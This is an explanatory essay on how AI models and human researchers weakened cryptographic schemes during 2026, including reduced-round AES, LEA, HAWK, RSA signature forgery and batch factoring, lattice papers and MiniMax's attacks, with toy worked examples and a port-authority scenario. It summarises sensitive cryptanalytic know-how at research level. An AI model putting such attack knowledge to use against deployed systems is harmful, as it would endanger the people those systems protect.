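| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2^99 steps, 2^105 chosen plaintexts | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 steps, 2^105 chosen plaintexts |
| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2^86 steps, 2^98 pairs of plaintexts | under an hour on a desktop computer, under 2^30 plaintexts |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | over 2^90 decryptions, over 2^70 pairs of plaintexts | practical |

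LEA is an international standard for low-power devices, and Serpent was a finalist in the competition that AES won. Anthropic also reports gains of less than a factor of ten against the stream cipher Salsa20 (the predecessor of ChaCha), SHA-1 and the hash function Poseidon. The LEA work was preliminary, and Anthropic didn't yet know exactly how many plaintexts the attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover, or how well the attack extends to 14 rounds.

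The model took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The LEA attack is easy to check, because anyone can pick a random key and see whether the program finds it. The smuggler could check a practical attack on the authority's generator just as easily, by seeing whether it correctly predicts the next day's warehouse.

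The LEA result is more worrying than the AES one. Human researchers had an attack on 13 rounds that nobody could run in practice, and the model replaced it with one that takes less than an hour. Full LEA has eleven more rounds than the new attack breaks.

### A test on 191 schemes

placeholder

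## Factoring, RSA and the lesson of the quantum attack

Attacks on AES-128 still reach only seven of its ten rounds, but factoring has turned out much easier than early users of RSA expected. RSA, a public-key scheme from 1977, depends on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. It matters to the port authority even if the authority's generator runs on AES, because the authority may have used RSA to send the seed to a second office.

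In a toy version, the second office picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the authority cubes it to get 64 and sends the remainder on division by 33, which is 31. The office raises 31 to its private exponent, 7, and again takes the remainder on division by 33, which is 4. The 7 works because 3 × 7 is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, so anyone who can factor 33 can calculate it. In real use, the product usually has 2,048 bits, or 617 digits. RSA is slow, so people normally use it only to send a short key or seed, and encrypt the message itself with a fast cipher.

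### Forty quadrillion years

In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* included a message encrypted with a 129-digit modulus, now called RSA-129, and a $100 prize for decrypting it. Ron Rivest, one of RSA's three inventors, had estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers working together over the internet factored the modulus and decrypted the message in April 1994, after eight months.

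Faster computers explain only a small part of the error. Early in 1978 RSA's inventors published a formula for the running time of a factoring method by Richard Schroeppel. For a 129-digit number it gives about 7 × 10^17 operations, which would take 23,000 years at a million operations a second. The volunteers used roughly 5,000 years of computing at that speed, so the formula was right to within a factor of about five. Rivest's figure was more than a trillion times too long even for the computers of 1977.

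### Finding two numbers with the same square

The security proof of Blum-Blum-Shub uses the fact that two numbers with the same square modulo N usually reveal a factor of N. The best factoring methods search for such a pair. To factor 1,649, for example, we can square numbers a little above its square root and keep the remainders:

- 41² = 1,681, which leaves 32.
- 43² = 1,849, which leaves 200.

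Dividing 41² and 43² by 1,649 leaves remainders of 32 and 200. Neither is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80². Dividing 41 × 43 by 1,649 leaves 114, so 114 and 80 have the same square modulo 1,649. Their difference, 34, shares the factor 17 with 1,649, which is 17 × 97.

Remainders with only small prime factors are easy to combine into a square, and most of the work goes into finding enough of them. The quadratic sieve, which the RSA-129 volunteers used, does this for numbers close to the square root of N. The number field sieve, which grew out of an idea of John Pollard's in 1988, moves part of the calculation into a different number system. The numbers it has to test are much smaller there, so more of them have only small factors. Thomé (2022), in *The Number Field Sieve*, gives its running time, which for large N is about

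e^(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

The formula for the quadratic sieve has 1/2 in place of both fractions and 1 in place of 1.92. For a number the size of RSA-129, the two formulas give about the same amount of work. For a 2,048-bit modulus, the number field sieve needs nearly a billion times less work. Pollard's idea at first worked only for numbers of a special form, but others extended it to all numbers within a few years. An attack that works only in special cases can therefore lead to a general one.

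Since then, nobody has published a method for ordinary computers with an exponent below 1/3. On 25 November 2026, Google's Cogentic system published a proof that factoring can be done with an exponent of 1/3. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best previous proven result, from 1992, had an exponent of 1/2. Cryptographers had been choosing key lengths by a formula that depended on unproven assumptions. In BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), Charles Guillemet of the hardware-wallet company Ledger points out that the proof gives no faster attack and no reason to change key lengths. The proof limits how hard factoring can be, but a much faster method could still exist.

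### The records of September 2026

Cryptographers use factoring records to decide how long keys should be. Some of the main ones are:

| Number | Digits | Bits | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 129 | 426 | April 1994 |
| RSA-155 | 155 | 512 | August 1999 |
| RSA-768 | 232 | 768 | December 2009 |
| RSA-240 | 240 | 795 | December 2019 |
| RSA-250 | 250 | 829 | February 2020 |
| RSA-260 | 260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 |
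| RSA-896 | 270 | 896 | 19 September 2026 |

Eric Lu factored RSA-260, apparently without AI, though Scientific American mentions conflicting reports. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 with Claude's help. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both 135-digit factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The job used no new algorithm. It took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which means roughly 1,100 GPUs ran at once. By the number field sieve formula, factoring RSA-896 takes only about seven times as much work as factoring RSA-250. The larger change is in who can factor such numbers, since six specialists set the 2019 and 2020 records with software their own group had developed.

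A 2,048-bit modulus is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896, according to the anonymous tracker *Is RSA broken?* (2026). At the speed of Weis's run, factoring it would take about a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs, and better engineering alone will not close that gap.

### Cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys

In November 2026 Google DeepMind and outside cryptographers published two results on 1,024-bit RSA. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) describes them as two weaknesses that AI agents found. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки* (Antipov, 2026) gives less dramatic details.

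One result is an attack that forges RSA signatures. The owner of an RSA key signs a message by applying the private exponent to it. The attacker first gets a signing device to sign about four billion chosen values, and can then calculate a valid signature that the device never produced. Another group had demonstrated this in September. DeepMind's two agents repeated it in under four days and cut the computation from 1,380 core-years to 391, mainly through better code. The agents used a simulated signing device and a test problem known in advance. The attack doesn't apply to a device that hashes each message itself before signing.

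Factoring the same modulus would take 500,000 to a million core-years, over a thousand times more computation than the forgery, which never recovers the private key. Anyone who can factor the modulus can break RSA, but nobody has proved that breaking RSA requires factoring, and the attack that takes the least computation here avoids it. The September technique also lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026).

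DeepMind's other result is a plan for factoring many keys together. *Batch NFS* (Bernstein and Lange, 2014) had already shown that some of the sieve's work can serve more than one modulus of the same length. DeepMind calculates that after a preparation requiring about as much computation as breaking one key, each further 1,024-bit key would take about one-thirtieth as much, or roughly 17,000 to 33,000 core-years. Nobody has yet implemented the method.

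The forgery run used up to 300,000 processor cores. With that many cores running continuously, factoring a single 1,024-bit key by the ordinary method would take two or three years. NIST stopped allowing new signatures with such keys years ago, and Kovacs reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026) that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

### How Shor's algorithm factors 15

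In 1994, the year RSA-129 was factored, Peter Shor published a method that a quantum computer could use to factor a number of any practical size. The method also uses two numbers with the same square, but it finds them through a repeating pattern.

To factor 15, pick a number that shares no factor with it, such as 7, and divide each of its powers by 15:

| Power of 7 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
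|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 7 | 4 | 13 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 1 |

The remainders repeat every four steps, so the period is 4. Halfway through the period the remainder is 4, and its square leaves 1, so 4 and 1 have the same square modulo 15. Their difference is 3 and their sum is 5, which are the factors of 15. (Some choices fail because the period is odd or the halfway remainder is N − 1. For an RSA modulus, at least half of the choices work.)

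The only hard step is finding the period. For a 2,048-bit modulus it can have more than 600 digits, so no computer can list the powers until they repeat. A quantum computer can put many exponents into a superposition and calculate all their remainders together. Suppose it does this for the exponents 0 to 15, and reading out the remainder gives 4. The superposition then contains only the exponents that produce a 4, which are 2, 6, 10 and 14. These are four apart, but reading out the exponent gives only one of them. Another run would probably produce a different remainder and a different set of exponents, so comparing the two readings wouldn't reveal the period.

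An operation called the quantum Fourier transform solves this problem. It replaces the exponents with sixteen frequencies, numbered 0 to 15. Amplitudes can point in any direction, like arrows on a sheet of paper, and each exponent adds one arrow to each frequency. At frequency 1, the arrows from 2, 6, 10 and 14 point at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees, so they cancel. At frequency 4 they all point the same way and add up. This happens only at 0, 4, 8 and 12, and each of these comes up a quarter of the time:

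| Frequency read out | As a fraction of 16 | Period it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 2, which a quick check rules out |
| 12 | 3/4 | 4 |

If the remainder had been 13 instead of 4, the exponents would have been 3, 7, 11 and 15. All the arrows at a given frequency would have turned by the same angle, so the table would be the same. The transform therefore shows the pattern's spacing but not where it starts.

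### How large a quantum computer it takes

Longer keys are a poor defence against Shor's algorithm. In the table below, the second column applies the number field sieve formula without its unknown constant factors. The last two columns come from Craig Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025). Toffoli gates are the operations that use most of the computing resources, and a logical qubit is a reliable qubit built from many unreliable ones.

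| Length of modulus | Steps on an ordinary computer | Toffoli gates | Logical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 2^87 | 1.1 billion | 742 |
| 2,048 bits | 2^117 | 6.5 billion | 1,399 |
| 4,096 bits | 2^156 | 40 billion | 2,692 |
| 8,192 bits | 2^208 | 270 billion | 5,261 |

Lengthening an RSA modulus from 2,048 to 8,192 bits makes it far too hard for any ordinary computer to factor, but a quantum computer would need only about 42 times as many gates to factor it.

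Today's qubits make errors far too often to run billions of gates, so each logical qubit takes hundreds of physical ones. A 2012 estimate was that factoring a 2,048-bit modulus would take about a billion physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) reduced this to 20 million, assuming one error per thousand gates and a microsecond for each round of error correction. Gidney's 2025 design needs under a million physical qubits and takes less than a week. It uses more than twice as many Toffoli gates as the 2019 design, but fewer than a quarter as many logical qubits.

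The estimates are still falling. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that work by Google Quantum AI and the start-up Oratomic could put RSA and elliptic-curve schemes at risk sooner than many scientists predicted. Elliptic-curve schemes depend on a version of the discrete logarithm problem, which Shor's algorithm also solves.

### What the attack needed

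When RSA appeared, nobody had proposed a quantum computer, so experts estimated the difficulty of factoring only for ordinary computers. Some people conclude from Shor's algorithm that we should expect more surprises, particularly from a superintelligence.

The physics behind quantum computers, however, was already fifty years old in 1977. People still had to think of computing with it and then find Shor's algorithm. Nobody has found a physical process that would compute much faster than a quantum computer, so another surprise of this kind may require new physics, while a new algorithm for existing computers would not. The number field sieve was such an algorithm, and it is the better precedent for what a superintelligent cryptanalyst might do.

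The other lesson is that Shor's algorithm works only because factoring has a hidden period. The powers of 7, modulo the number being factored, repeat at a fixed interval. AES in counter mode has no similar pattern, since it never produces the same block twice under one key. Quantum computers can still attack it with Grover's search, but a longer key makes up for that. Strong public-key schemes need some extra structure, as Impagliazzo and Rudich's theorem implies, but pseudorandom generators don't.

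A scheme without number theory can still contain a period by accident. The Even-Mansour cipher combines a message x with a secret key by exclusive-or, puts the result through a fixed public scrambling P, and combines the output with a second key. Suppose an attacker combines the ciphertext of x with P(x) in the same way. Replacing x with x combined with the first key swaps the two values of P being combined, so the result stays the same and the first key is a hidden period. Hidenori Kuwakado and Masakatu Morii showed in 2012 that a quantum computer could find this key with about as many encryptions as the key has bits, whereas ordinary attacks on a cipher with 128-bit blocks take about 2^64 steps.

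This attack works only if the device that holds the key encrypts superpositions of messages, whereas the smuggler sees only which warehouse the inspectors visit. But the example shows that the absence of a known period in AES is an observation about one design, and no theorem rules a period out.

The second lesson, which is more useful to the authority, is that less structure seems to give an attacker fewer ways in. RSA, the older discrete-logarithm schemes and elliptic curves had seemed independent of one another, but a single idea defeated all three because they share a kind of structure. The well-studied symmetric primitives lost little security. This is good evidence for the lesson, though it comes from only one new method of attack. Ciphers can also have weaknesses unrelated to periods, as the 2026 attack on 13 rounds of LEA showed.

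### How much warning there would be

A quantum attack can't work until someone builds a machine to run it. More than thirty years after Shor published his factoring algorithm, the largest number factored with it on real hardware is 21, according to *Is RSA broken?*. Governments and companies have used the time to design replacements for RSA. NIST plans to deprecate 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035.

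Tracking progress in quantum hardware gives less warning of an attack than it seems to, because the size of the machine needed to break RSA keeps falling. It fell about a thousandfold between 2012 and 2025, entirely through theoretical improvements. A superintelligent cryptanalyst might reduce it much further and find that an existing machine is nearly large enough.

A fast factoring algorithm for ordinary computers could come without warning, because it would run on machines that already exist and its discoverer could keep it secret. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out essentially the same scheme as RSA in 1973, and the agency said nothing about it until 1997. Factoring records wouldn't necessarily reveal a breakthrough, because they include only published results. Anyone who could factor 2,048-bit numbers could prove it without revealing the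 method by publishing the factors of the RSA challenge number of that length, but someone who wanted to use the ability secretly wouldn't publish them.

In late November 2026, after Aaronson wrote about unpublished results at AI laboratories, a rumour spread that one laboratory had broken RSA. On 27 November he added that the breakthrough posed no imminent danger to any system in use (America 2.0, 2026, *Has RSA encryption been broken?*). Three days later, Germany's information security agency was still "intensively reviewing" claims about 2,048-bit RSA (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). The papers Anthropic published that day were about lattice schemes. An NSA warning prompted more rumours, but by 5 December there was still no public evidence of a break (Stone, 2026, *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*). The German agency had spent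 time on a claim that came with no paper, algorithm or factored key, because it had no quick way to rule the claim out.

### Opening a recorded seed later

Suppose the authority sends its seed to the second office under 2,048-bit RSA, and the smuggler records the 256-byte encrypted message. If factoring becomes easy six years later, the smuggler can decrypt the seed, run the public generator and read off every future inspection. This works even if AES is perfectly secure, and a 256-bit seed is no safer than a 128-bit one.

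Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* calls this a "store now, decrypt later" attack. It is the main reason the company has already moved traffic in Chrome and on its own networks to ML-KEM, a lattice-based post-quantum scheme. Signatures are usually less urgent, because a forged signature can't change a decision someone has already made.

Elliptic-curve key exchanges normally use new secrets each time, so an attacker who steals a long-term key can't use it to decrypt old messages. But an attacker who recorded the exchanges can calculate the secrets of each one from the recording once the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem becomes easy to solve.

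Changing the seed often helps more. An inspection has to stay secret only until it happens. If the authority sends an independent seed every month, a recorded message that the smuggler decrypts six years later reveals only past inspections. This fails if the authority encrypts each new seed under the previous one, because the smuggler could decrypt the first message, use that seed to decrypt the second, and continue up to the present month. Once factoring takes less than a month, even independent seeds sent under RSA give no protection. If the authority delivers the seeds by hand, the smuggler has no message to record.

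## How the newer public-key assumptions have fared against AI

An authority that can't deliver every seed by hand could replace RSA with a post-quantum scheme, meaning a public-key scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Most of these schemes depend on problems that cryptographers have studied for far less time than factoring, and some have already turned out to be easy. Their record is some evidence of how often a new idea breaks a trusted hardness assumption, and of what AI has added.

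### SIKE and a theorem from 1997

In July 2022 NIST moved SIKE, a key-exchange scheme, into the fourth round of its competition for post-quantum standards. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that recovered a key for SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Longer keys gave little protection, since the attack broke the version meant to match AES-256 in less than a day.

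SIKE uses a huge network in which each point is an elliptic curve and each link is a formula that carries one curve to another. In the smallest version, one party's secret is a route of 137 links with about three choices for each, which makes roughly 2^217 possible routes. The public key gives the curve at the end of the route. An attacker who knows only the two ends can search from both at once, which still takes about 2^108 steps.

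To agree on a shared secret, each party must publish the end points of its secret route and also where that route takes two marked points on the starting curve, so that the other party can continue from there. Cryptographers knew this gave away extra information. In 2017 Christophe Petit used it to attack some unbalanced variants, but nobody saw how to use it against SIKE itself.

Castryck and Decru's attack uses a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 about surfaces formed by gluing two curves together. The theorem lets an attacker test a guess at a single step of the route, because a certain surface splits into two curves if the guess is right and almost never does otherwise. The attacker can therefore find the route one step at a time, in a few hundred tests.

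SIKE relied on secret isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. It was broken because it also had to publish where each secret isogeny sent certain points, so that two parties could compute the same key. Finding an isogeny from the two curves alone still seems to be hard, and newer schemes depend on that. SIKE's design had survived eleven years of study, and the theorem that broke it came from a part of mathematics that few cryptographers read. A superintelligent cryptanalyst that knew the whole literature could find many such links between existing theorems and cryptographic schemes without inventing any new mathematics.

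In July 2020 NIST took fifteen schemes into the third round of the competition. Within about two years, people using ordinary computers and no AI had badly damaged three of them: SIKE and the signature schemes Rainbow and GeMSS. Ward Beullens broke the smallest version of Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop. One in five is a high failure rate for schemes that had already passed two rounds of expert review.

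### Lattices in two dimensions

Most of the schemes that NIST later standardised use lattices, which are regular grids of points. One lattice can be built from two arrows, (4, 1) and (−1, 3), where the first number is the distance east and the second the distance north. It consists of every point you can reach by adding and subtracting whole numbers of these arrows. The arrows (17, 14) and (10, 9) produce the same points, but they are longer and point in nearly the same direction.

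Suppose someone takes the lattice point (7, 5) and nudges it to (8, 5). One way to undo the nudge is to write (8, 5) as a combination of the two arrows and round to whole numbers:

| Arrows | Amounts needed for (8, 5) | Rounded | Lattice point | Distance from (8, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) and (−1, 3) | 2.23 and 0.92 | 2 and 1 | (7, 5) | 1 |
| (17, 14) and (10, 9) | 1.69 and −2.08 | 2 and −2 | (14, 10) | 7.8 |

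Because only the short arrows lead back to the right point, a simple public-key scheme could publish the long arrows and keep the short ones as the private key.

In two dimensions, an attacker could find the private key by repeatedly subtracting the shorter arrow from the longer one. The pair (17, 14) and (10, 9) becomes (7, 5) and (10, 9), then (7, 5) and (3, 4), then (4, 1) and (3, 4), and finally (4, 1) and (−1, 3). Real schemes use hundreds of dimensions, where no such simple rule works. The number of steps in the best general attacks grows exponentially with the dimension.

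ML-KEM, the standard for exchanging keys, hides its secret in equations with small errors. In a toy version, the secret is the pair 3 and 5, and we keep only remainders on division by 17. Four times the first number plus seven times the second is 47, which leaves a remainder of 13, but the scheme adds an error of 1 and publishes 14. Nine times the first plus twice the second is 37, which leaves 3, and the scheme publishes 3 because the error this time is 0. Solving the two published equations by school algebra gives 11 and 3, so the single error of 1 has changed both numbers. More equations give enough information to determine the true secret, but recovering it requires finding the lattice point closest to the published answers.

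Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that certain random lattice problems are at least as hard as the worst cases of a related lattice problem, and Oded Regev extended this to equations with errors in 2005. An attack that worked on random keys would therefore solve every instance of a problem that mathematicians have studied for its own sake. Nobody has proved a similar link between random and worst cases for NP-complete problems.

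### The price of short keys

An unstructured lattice in 500 dimensions can take 250,000 numbers to describe. To save space, ML-KEM uses lattices with a symmetry. In two dimensions the symmetry is a quarter turn, which takes (4, 1) to (−1, 4). A lattice built from those two arrows looks the same after the turn, so one arrow is enough to describe it. (The earlier lattice doesn't contain (−1, 4) and has no such symmetry.)

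In 256 dimensions, the counterpart of a quarter turn shifts each of an arrow's numbers one place along and moves the last one to the front with its sign reversed. Repeating this produces 256 arrows from one. ML-KEM combines several such blocks into a module lattice. The smallest ML-KEM public key is 800 bytes, compared with 9,616 for the smallest version of FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices.

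The symmetry might help attackers as well. In 2014 researchers at GCHQ explained that they had abandoned their structured lattice scheme, Soliloquy, after finding a quantum attack on it. That attack relied on special features of Soliloquy's keys. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the best practical attacks on ML-KEM still ignore the symmetry and treat a structured lattice as if it were an unstructured one of the same size.

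### HAWK

HAWK is a lattice signature scheme that reached the third round of a later NIST competition. Its lattice is the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates. The signer picks a set of arrows that generate the grid and publishes only their lengths and the angles between them. Anyone who can use these to work out how the arrows lie on the grid can forge signatures.

Reversing all the directions in any lattice leaves it unchanged, but this symmetry doesn't help an attacker. Mathematicians had proved that an efficient way to find a nontrivial symmetry of HAWK's lattice would lead to an attack, but nobody knew whether such a symmetry could feasibly be found. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that improved the attack on seven-round AES, had found one. A symmetry maps short vectors to short vectors, so each short vector an attacker finds can yield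 another.

An attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key of HAWK-256, a small test version, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. According to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, this turned an impractical attack into one that takes a few hours on one server. The attack still takes exponential time and remains impractical against larger keys. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but HAWK's main appeal was its short keys and signatures. Birch reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme.

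Finding, developing and checking the attack took the model about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Its supervisor knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on organising the work. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One found the key idea but dismissed it as infeasible, another worked out how to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the symmetry.

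### The November lattice papers

The HAWK attack applies to no other scheme. On 30 November, however, Anthropic published four papers by unreleased Claude models on the lattices behind ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. One gives a new quantum attack, and the other three support the security of lattice schemes (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). All four papers include computer-checked proofs. Anthropic had shared drafts two weeks earlier with the US government and with cryptographers who went on to form the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group has 21 members from universities and industry (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*).

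CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the panel's verdict that, for a fixed number of blocks with n dimensions each, the attack takes n^O(log n) steps on a quantum computer. This running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. With the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, going from n = 256 to n = 512 raises the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^81. An exponential attack that took 2^128 steps at n = 256 would take 2^256 at n = 512.

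The constants in the new attack's running time are so large that, by the panel's estimate, even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what it needs against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. By comparison, Shor's algorithm needs about 2^33 of its most resource-intensive gates to factor a 2,048-bit RSA modulus. The new attack is therefore galactic (too slow at any practical size). Older attacks need far fewer operations, though still far too many to carry out. The new attack gains on them only as n grows, but both standards keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks.

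Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. The panel regards this, together with the three supporting papers, as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. The strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the attacks, and the panel has asked AI laboratories to publish which schemes resisted attack, which methods were tried and how much effort was made. Without this information, a published list of successful attacks makes cryptography as a whole look weaker than it is, and a scheme may be missing from the list only because it received little attention.

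Human experts had already had one scare over unstructured lattices. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for a wide class of lattice problems, and other researchers took eight days to find a fatal error. Computer-checked proofs make such a false alarm much less likely, so cryptographers have less reason to hope that the next surprising attack will turn out to be wrong.

CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October that result concerned logical formulas, and by the end of November people had extended it to lattices. As with Shor's algorithm, one idea weakened assumptions that had looked independent, so several unbroken schemes may not be separate safeguards.

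The panel expects the quantum attack to improve but doesn't know whether it will ever work at the sizes in use. The number field sieve is a reason for caution, since it too began with an idea that worked only in special cases. Anthropic told Otto's outlet that it was somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run, though it still counts them among the strongest public-key algorithms available. The panel recommends going ahead with the two standards, because a far smaller quantum computer would break the older schemes. It also recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics.

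The port authority can easily combine two schemes. It can send the second office a random string R encrypted with ML-KEM, and the exclusive-or of R and the seed encrypted with a different kind of scheme. Each string on its own is perfectly random, so the smuggler would have to break both schemes to learn the seed. Classic McEliece, which dates from 1978, is a good choice for the second scheme. It hides messages by adding errors that only the holder of the private key can remove. Its smallest public key is 261,120 bytes, which is inconvenient for a web browser but not for an office that receives one seed a month.

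### MiniMax's attacks

The Chinese company MiniMax also targeted McEliece in a batch of attacks by an internal model, which it published on 20 November. The model recovered 94 private keys in a public McEliece challenge, 55 of which nobody had found before, and its attack ran up to 43,400 times faster than existing programs, according to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026). The challenge uses reduced key sizes so that people can measure progress. A 43,400-fold speed-up removes about 15 bits of security, and some of the speed-up may come from better engineering, as it did in the RSA forgery.

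MiniMax's model did more damage to two former NIST candidates, LOCKER and ROLLO-I. They resemble McEliece but measure the size of an error by the rank of a table of numbers, which allows shorter keys. Researchers found better attacks on the underlying problem in 2020, and NIST dropped ROLLO that year, but nobody had a practical attack on the full schemes. MiniMax reports that its model shrank the system of equations for LOCKER from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes and then recovered the shared secret in two seconds. It also reports that the model recovered an equivalent private key for the 128-bit version of ROLLO-I in about six seconds.

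The model also found mistakes in the schemes' published code. In the routine that checks signatures in the signature scheme DRS, a programmer had typed & instead of &&, a different version of "and". The model used this to forge signatures from the public key alone in under a second. TechNode notes that nothing in the published work attacks AES, RSA or SHA-256. But the attack on LOCKER is the same kind of advance as the attack on 13 rounds of LEA.

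In a study by Naskręcki, attacks broke eight published constructions without solving the hard problems on which their security was supposed to rest. A correct reduction covering the attack would have made this impossible, so the proof for each construction must have been missing or mistaken, or must not have covered the attack. Such errors are more likely in complicated constructions. AES in counter mode, by contrast, has a proof short enough for a student to check.

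### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December the NSA told operators of America's classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum schemes. One reason it gave was that AI companies had told the government about recent discoveries affecting the security of cryptographic systems now in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies named neither the companies nor the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

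On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the technical head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the warning concerned a new and valid discovery about algorithms other than those in the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Some press reports had taken the warning to be about those papers, which had appeared two days before it. Whitehouse expected only states, not ordinary criminals, to be able to exploit the discovery.

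Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries, and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum schemes in the first half of 2027, years earlier than intended.

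The public record as of 6 December comes to this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do the undisclosed weaknesses exist? | Yes, according to both companies and the British agency |
| Are they the ones in the lattice papers? | No, according to the same three |
| Which algorithms do they affect? | Nobody has disclosed this |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Nobody has disclosed this |
| How much computing would an attack take? | Nobody has disclosed this |
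| Can anyone break 2,048-bit RSA? | Rumours only |

The companies' statement confirms Aaronson's secondhand report that the laboratories had unpublished results. Aaronson was much less sure what the results were and warned that the details might have been garbled in retelling. Any account that names an algorithm could still be wrong for that reason.

Outsiders can make some guesses about the secret from the advice. The weaknesses are probably in public-key schemes such as RSA or elliptic curves, because the remedy is to replace those schemes, which would not fix a weakness in AES or SHA-256. The NSA wants operators to adopt a suite of algorithms that includes AES with 256-bit keys. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's guidance also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for some equipment. The NSA would hardly suggest this if it knew of an attack that could break RSA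 at every key size with little computation, but it might if the attack needed a lot of computation or worked only on shorter keys.

These guesses depend on the agency being candid. Soghoian (2026) observes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that many cryptographers distrust the NSA, that NIST has named no algorithm either, and that the outside experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret. According to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed being briefed and called it "a big deal".

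The episode shows that attacks on deployed cryptography can exist before the public has clear warning of them. At least two laboratories had new attacks while the public had heard only rumours. Both chose to tell the government, but someone who wanted to keep the attacks secret would not have done so.

### What this means for generators

The NIST competition alone is weak evidence that symmetric primitives hold up better than public-key schemes, and therefore that generators are safe. Three of the fifteen schemes in the third round failed. SPHINCS+ and Picnic, the two signatures built entirely from symmetric primitives, were not among them, but if the three failures had been random, both would still have survived with a probability of 63 per cent.

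Anthropic's July results allow a better comparison, because the same model attacked both HAWK and AES at about the same cost. It roughly halved the bits of security of the complete HAWK scheme. Against AES it gained only eight to ten bits, and only on a version reduced to seven rounds. The difference fits the idea that structure is what attackers exploit. But AES is also about twenty years older than HAWK and has had far more scrutiny, and one pair of results can't separate the two explanations.

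MiniMax's results suggest that scrutiny matters a great deal. Its model also found collisions in Waterfall and Blender, two former candidates for the SHA-3 standard, in at most a few seconds. Neither hash function has public-key structure, and neither had received much attention since the competition. A collision wouldn't help the smuggler, but this is still a reason for the port authority to use AES or ChaCha20 rather than an obscure cipher that nobody has yet broken.

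A firmer argument is that if even one public-key scheme is secure, some pseudorandom generator is too. Any secure public-key scheme contains a one-way function, since nobody can efficiently work back from the public key to the random choices that produced it, and a generator can be built from any one-way function. But generators could remain secure even if every public-key scheme were broken, as in Minicrypt. The failures in this record therefore count only weakly against generators, while the survival of unstructured lattices under a deliberate search by strong models counts in their favour.

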